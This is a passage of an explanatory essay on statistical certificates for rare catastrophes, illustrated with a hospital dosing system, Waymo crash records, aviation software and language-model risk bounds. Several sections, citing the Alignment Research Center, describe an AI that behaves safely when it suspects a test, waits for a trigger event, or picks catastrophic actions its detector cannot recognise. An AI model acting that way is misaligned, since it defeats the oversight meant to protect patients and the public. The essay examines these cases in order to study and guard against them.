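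The limit on K₁ alone would give 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, which is 37 times higher. System F could pass at all three levels, but system G would exceed the strictest limit by a factor of 100.

The extra levels are useful mainly when small failures occur. If none of the 4.1 million batches killed anyone, the zero-failure bound on K₁ alone would limit expected deaths to 0.00073 per batch, and the extra levels would be unnecessary. With 300 single deaths in the sample, the zero-failure bound does not apply, but the three-level test can still succeed.

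Even so, a hospital network that doses 200,000 people a year would mix only 200 such batches annually and need about 20,000 years to reach 4.1 million, so most of the cases would have to come from simulation. The levels also count ten deaths the same as 99, which is a smaller version of the original problem. More levels would reduce it, and a level for permanent injury would cover the destroyed kidneys that now count only as ordinary loss.

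A developer could avoid dividing δ by putting a confidence band around the whole distribution of losses, as *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) does. The same band then gives bounds on the average loss, value at risk and conditional value at risk. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) recommends such a band for checking several properties of a system at once. But the standard band it uses is equally wide everywhere, so for rare events it is as wasteful as Hoeffding's inequality and far more wasteful than dividing δ.

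### Harm without a known ceiling

The bound of 0.0027 depends on the ceiling of 1,000 deaths. If a failure could kill 100,000 people, the same three limits would allow about 0.1 expected deaths per batch. If a catastrophe could kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, a single limit of 0.0001 would allow about 800,000 expected deaths per case.

Without a ceiling on harm, a test cannot bound the expected harm. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) explains this with an event that has probability τ and causes a harm of v/τ, which adds v to the expected harm however small τ is. Suppose the pharmacy measures harm in dollars, and one batch in a billion leads to a loss of \$1 trillion. This adds \$1,000 to the expected loss per batch, but a test of 30,000 batches has only a 0.003% chance of including such a batch. A longer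 test does not solve the problem, because it could still miss a rarer event with a larger loss.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the general result, the Bahadur–Savage theorem. If a method gives valid confidence intervals for the average of an unbounded quantity under every distribution with a finite average, its intervals have infinite expected length. The same obstacle applies to conditional value at risk, which is at least as large as the average, but not to value at risk. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) bounds value at risk without assuming anything about how heavy the tail is, but its bounds for conditional value at risk require such an assumption. A developer can therefore bound the probability of a catastrophe without knowing how bad it could be.

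Some theorems replace the ceiling with a weaker assumption. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assume that the average of H^(1+s) is at most M, for some s between 0 and 1. For a single fixed system, the sample estimate then exceeds the true conditional value at risk by at most

(2/α) M^(1/(1+s)) (ln(2/δ)/n)^(s/(1+s)).

With s = 0.5, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. The developer also has to know M beforehand, because the rare event that could make the expected harm enormous could also make M enormous, and the developer couldn't learn either from the sample.

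They also show that when harm varies this much, a single extreme case in the sample can make the learner choose the worse of two systems, even when the other is clearly better. The probability of this error falls only slowly as the sample grows.

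## What a certificate of low catastrophe probability covers

A test result becomes a certificate once someone writes down what it applies to. Suppose a hospital network has chosen a lethal dose as its catastrophe, and a developer has run a held-out test on 30,000 records without finding one. The full certificate might look like this:

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | A dose that would kill the patient described in the record, as judged by a reviewing pharmacist |
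| Population | Adult inpatients of the network, in the proportions of January to June 2026 |
| Version | Release 4.2 of the dosing system, including its input software |
| Limit | A catastrophe probability of at most α = 0.0001 per dose |
| Confidence | δ = 0.05, for one test planned in advance |
| Test data | 30,000 records drawn at random from the population and kept out of training, with no lethal dose found |

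The zero-failure bound relates the limit, the confidence level and the amount of test data, and 30,000 records are just enough to support the limit at the stated confidence. The bound holds only if the event, the population and the version are specified correctly, and a mistake in any of these can cause an error far larger than the sampling error. The limit also applies to each dose, so the risk accumulates over many doses.

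### Lethal doses that the reviewer misses

Suppose the pharmacist recognizes only 80% of lethal doses. The test then limits the rate of *recognized* lethal doses, 0.8p, to 0.0001, so p may be as high as 0.0001/0.8 = 0.000125. Lowering the bound on p to 0.0001 takes about 37,500 records.

The developer also has to measure the pharmacist's 80% catch rate, for example by hiding 100 known lethal doses among the records. If the pharmacist finds 80 of them, the exact binomial method shows only that the catch rate is at least 71%, at δ = 0.025. The main test uses the other 0.025, and the developer then needs about 52,000 records without a lethal dose.

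*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to language models that screen the inputs of other systems. For each candidate prompt for the judge, the method counts how many malicious inputs in a labelled sample the judge lets through. It puts a Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss rate and divides δ among the candidates. Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound usefulness on harmless inputs.

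Hidden test doses measure only how well the pharmacist catches the dangers that someone thought to include. If a new medicine interacts fatally with the drug and no pharmacist knows it yet, the catch rate for those deaths is zero, and dividing by it gives no bound. Neither a million clean records nor a second pharmacist trained from the same textbooks would help.

The Alignment Research Center considers this problem for AI systems that are more capable than their judges. Its default plan uses a weaker, trusted AI as the catastrophe detector and gives it advantages such as more time and the chance to question the stronger system. A detector that catches only some catastrophic actions can still help tell a dangerous system from a safe one. But if the stronger system knows which catastrophic actions the detector has no chance of recognizing, it can take those actions and still look safe.

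False alarms do not invalidate a certificate, but they make it harder to obtain. If the pharmacist wrongly calls one safe dose in 10,000 lethal, even a perfect dosing system has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 records without a flag, so the developer will want a second opinion on every flagged dose. If the second reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the lethal doses among them, the catch rate drops from 80% to 72%, and the bound on p has to rise.

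### When the patients change

The *total variation distance* v between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of cases. The patients who would receive a lethal dose are one such set, so

p in deployment ≤ p in the test population + v.

With v = 0.01, the bound rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101. The average ordinary loss can rise by at most 0.01, which hardly matters, but the average combined loss can rise by about C × v = 10,000. Measuring catastrophes separately doesn't protect against this shift, which is a hundred times the 0.0001 limit.

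If a hospital opens a dialysis ward and dialysis patients become 1% of the total, a system that was never tested on them could, in the worst case, give them all a lethal dose. To keep such a shift from adding more than 0.0001 to p, the hospital network would have to know that its mix of patients matches the test population to within one patient in 10,000. It can't check this by comparing samples, because records with a dozen fields have far too many possible values.

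The network can do better if every kind of patient it treats was present in the test population. Suppose no kind is more than w times as common in deployment as it was there. Each lethal case then counts at most w times as much, so

p in deployment ≤ w × p in the test population.

If kidney patients go from 10% to 20% of the total, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the first bound is 0.1001, which is too large to be useful. The largest ratio is 2, so the second bound is 0.0002, and testing 60,000 records instead of 30,000 brings that bound back to the limit. The second bound requires that the ratio be at most 2 for every kind of patient. If the network knows only that the squared ratio averages 4 over the test population, the best general bound is √(4 × 0.0001) = 0.02.

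The ratio is infinite for any kind of patient missing from the test population. If such patients make up a share v of deployment and the ratio is at most w for everyone else, then p is at most w × 0.0001 + v.

Driverless cars show how a change of setting can matter. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets but excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Even a good record on surface streets could not have shown whether the cars recognize a closed freeway lane.

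### Systems that recognize a test

Total variation distance also measures how easily one can tell test cases from real ones. If a case is equally likely to be either, nobody can guess which it is with a success rate above (1 + v)/2, so if a system guesses right 50.5% of the time, v is at least 0.01. Archived records usually have old dates and complete files, so a capable model could recognize nearly all of them. If it did, v would be close to 1 and the first bound would be useless.

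For most systems this does no harm, because the date on a record has no influence on the dose. It becomes a problem if the system's behaviour depends on whether it is being watched. The Alignment Research Center warns that an intelligent system with harmful aims might avoid catastrophic actions whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might occasionally mistake a test for real use, but if this happens once in a million tests, 30,000 tests have only a 3% chance of exposing it.

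The hospital can reduce the difference by running the system silently on patients as they arrive, while pharmacists continue to choose the doses, so that the test records are real and current. This test still does not cover a system that waits for an event the testers cannot reproduce. Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that waits for someone to publish the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

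### Groups hidden by the average

The certificate limits the average probability of catastrophe over all patients. The average could stay at 0.0001 even if a group that makes up 1% of patients had a catastrophe probability of 0.01, or if the system killed every patient in a group that makes up 0.01%.

An independent study of Waymo's cars found a difference of this kind. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. But in Austin, one of the four cities, the cars' crash rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's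 own figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. The two Austin results measure different crashes over different periods, so they do not contradict each other.

A hospital that wants the limit to hold in each of ten groups has to test each group separately. With δ divided by ten, that takes 53,000 records per group, or 530,000 in total.

### A new version of the system

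Strictly, an update ends the certificate, because the 30,000 records were used to test the old version. The developer can still use part of that evidence by comparing the two versions' doses, which a computer can do without a pharmacist. If the new version gives a different dose to a share u of patients, p can rise by at most u.

Suppose an update changes the dose for 1% of patients. Without further tests, the bound on p rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101. If a pharmacist reviews 600 of the changed doses and finds none lethal, then at most 0.5% of the changed doses are lethal, with 95% confidence. The changed doses therefore add at most 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005 to the bound, so p is at most 0.00015. The probability that this new bound is wrong is up to 0.10, because either test could have missed lethal doses by chance. To keep p within 0.0001 after the update, the developer needs the original test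 to establish a bound below 0.0001.

Waymo's published record mostly pools all its miles, whichever software the cars were running. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo replies in its documentation that recent miles make up most of the total, because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Splitting would indeed weaken them, since a release that had driven 30 million miles without a death could only support an upper bound of ten deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the rate for American drivers. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether each new release is ready.

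### Fatal crashes and test miles

That human rate comes from a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock at the research organization RAND. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure bound to calculate that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human-driven ones. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

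Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But people died in collisions during those miles. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car pulled into a parking lot. The rider landed in front of another vehicle and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In August 2026, after the mileage period ended, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

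With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 578 million miles in total without a third fatal crash. The comparison is rough because the human figure counts deaths instead of fatal crashes and includes freeways. Waymo likewise says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

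The bound depends heavily on how one defines the event. Understanding AI examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. If only deaths caused by a driverless car's own mistake counted, the death count might fall to zero, which would make the bound 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human benchmark would then also have to exclude deaths caused by somebody else, so it would be lower than 1.09.

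The evidence is much stronger for more frequent events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three crashes instead of an expected 58. Even the upper bound on the crash rate given three crashes, 0.029 per million miles, is about one-seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21.

### Software that must almost never fail

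Engineers faced the same obstacle with aircraft software. Under airliner guidance, a catastrophic failure should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, argued that testing cannot establish reliability at this level.

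A test without a lethal dose is also weak evidence that an equal number of future patients will all be safe. After 30,000 test records without a lethal dose, p may still be 0.0001, in which case there is only a 5% chance that none of the next 30,000 patients will receive one. Someone who regarded every value of p as equally likely before the test would put that chance at about one half. Developers who need more confidence need evidence other than test cases, such as a proof that the software can never exceed a maximum dose.

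In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where the only evidence is the distance driven without accidents. He points out that the inference assumes that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. For a car, the pattern of use includes the roads and the way people drive on them.

### Rare outputs of language models

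A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its catastrophe probability depends on both the prompts and the random choice of words. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) study the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. They count the harmful answers in a random sample and apply the Clopper–Pearson method to get an upper bound on that probability. They also compute lower bounds that hold with certainty.

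A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Adding up the probabilities of the distinct harmful answers found therefore gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal features to search first where harmful answers seem likely. If harmful answers have a total probability of one in a billion, random sampling needs around a billion answers to find one, while a well-guided search might find one quickly. A lower bound above α proves that the model exceeds the limit on that prompt. Because the search may have missed other harmful answers, a bound below α does not prove safety.

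*BEAVER* (2025) samples prompts from a distribution, uses deterministic bounds to classify each one as risky or not, then draws a statistical conclusion about the whole distribution. With 300 prompts per task and 95% confidence, at least 42% of adversarial prompts about private data were risky for each of five models. For toxic language, the lower bounds were between 83% and 90% for three of the models, but 14% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. These prompts were designed to cause trouble, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary users. A sample of 300 is also too small to certify a rate below 1%.

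*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies an upper bound on the risk of a model together with its safety filter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is below this bound. Like Learn then Test, the method can also certify a set of configurations while limiting the chance that any of them is wrongly included.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A company that tests a model on 1,000 prompts may release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how the model will behave at that larger scale. For each test prompt, they measure the *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This measure gives more information than a yes-or-no result, because a prompt that has never produced a harmful answer can still have an elicitation probability of one in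 10,000.

They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the negative logarithm of this probability should fall as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻² and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would probably have found no dangerous answers.

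Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten highest values in the test set. They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and generated 100,000 prompts for each. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword. This takes less compute than judging whole answers, but it is only a stand-in for real harm.

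Forecasts made from 900 prompts about the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

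A forecast like this is useful for finding dangers early, but it cannot replace the bound in a certificate. It has no δ, and a developer cannot tell whether a particular forecast is one that missed badly. It also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users do not adapt their requests after seeing the answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes another way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, also intended to guide release decisions.

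### Estimating the risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe by analysing the network's internal calculations, even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active for one input in ten. If the features are independent, the probability is 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling in practice.

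One version of the method describes the activity of each network layer with a bell curve and calculates how the curve changes from layer to layer. If the catastrophe detector is also a network, the curve at the last layer gives the probability that the detector fires. A developer could then train the system to lower this probability directly.

This estimate assumes the features are independent. If a single cause switches on all 20, the true probability is 0.1. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar counterexample to its own method, in which a network calculates the same complicated yes-or-no function in two different layers and checks whether the answers agree. The answers always agree, but a method that doesn't track how the first was calculated treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates the probability of agreement as one half.

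When Alignment Research Center published the proposal in 2024, the method had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments. The method is meant to produce a best guess instead of a proven bound, because accurate estimates are computationally intractable in general. The Center argues that a rough estimate could be enough to catch a deceptive system, since a system that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe should do so far more often than a harmless one does by accident. Such an estimate may be a good reason to investigate a model, but the hospital could not enter it in its certificate as p ≤ 0.0001 with 95% confidence.

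### Limits in standards and company policies

Some safety standards set numerical limits. The international standard IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in industry, defines four levels of reliability. For systems in continuous use, the strictest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies to the aircraft's systems. Aviation's software standard prescribes how carefully developers must write, review and test code, with stricter rules where a fault could be catastrophic, but it doesn't assign the code a failure probability.

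The frontier-safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 required stronger safeguards for models that reached certain capability thresholds, such as being able to give substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The policies did not set a maximum probability of catastrophe comparable to α. A capability threshold is easier to test than such a maximum, because testers can check whether a model can do a task often enough to matter, but it does not specify how often the safeguards may fail.

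### Corrections an auditor can make

If the developer reports p separately, an auditor can correct it for each weakness in the certificate. Suppose the test gave p ≤ 0.0001, the pharmacist catches 80% of lethal doses, some kinds of patient have become twice as common, and one patient in 1,000 is of a kind that was missing from the test. The corrected bound is

2 × 0.0001/0.8 + 0.001 = 0.00125,

which is 12.5 times the limit. At a price of 1,000,000 per death, the expected cost of catastrophe is at most 1,250. An auditor who prefers a price of 10,000 gets 12.5 without any new tests.

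A bound on the average combined loss is less useful. An auditor who knows C can divide the bound by C to get a bound on p, but learns almost nothing about everyday accuracy. Missed deaths also call for dividing by the catch rate, while a pharmacist's overly generous grading of everyday errors calls for a different correction, and an auditor who has only the total can't apply each correction to the right part.

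The separate figure also shows where more testing would help most. In the example, the new kind of patient accounts for 0.001 of the 0.00125. Testing 3,000 records from that group and finding no lethal dose would cut its share to about one in a million and the total to about 0.00025. Doubling the original test to 60,000 records would cut the total only to 0.001125.
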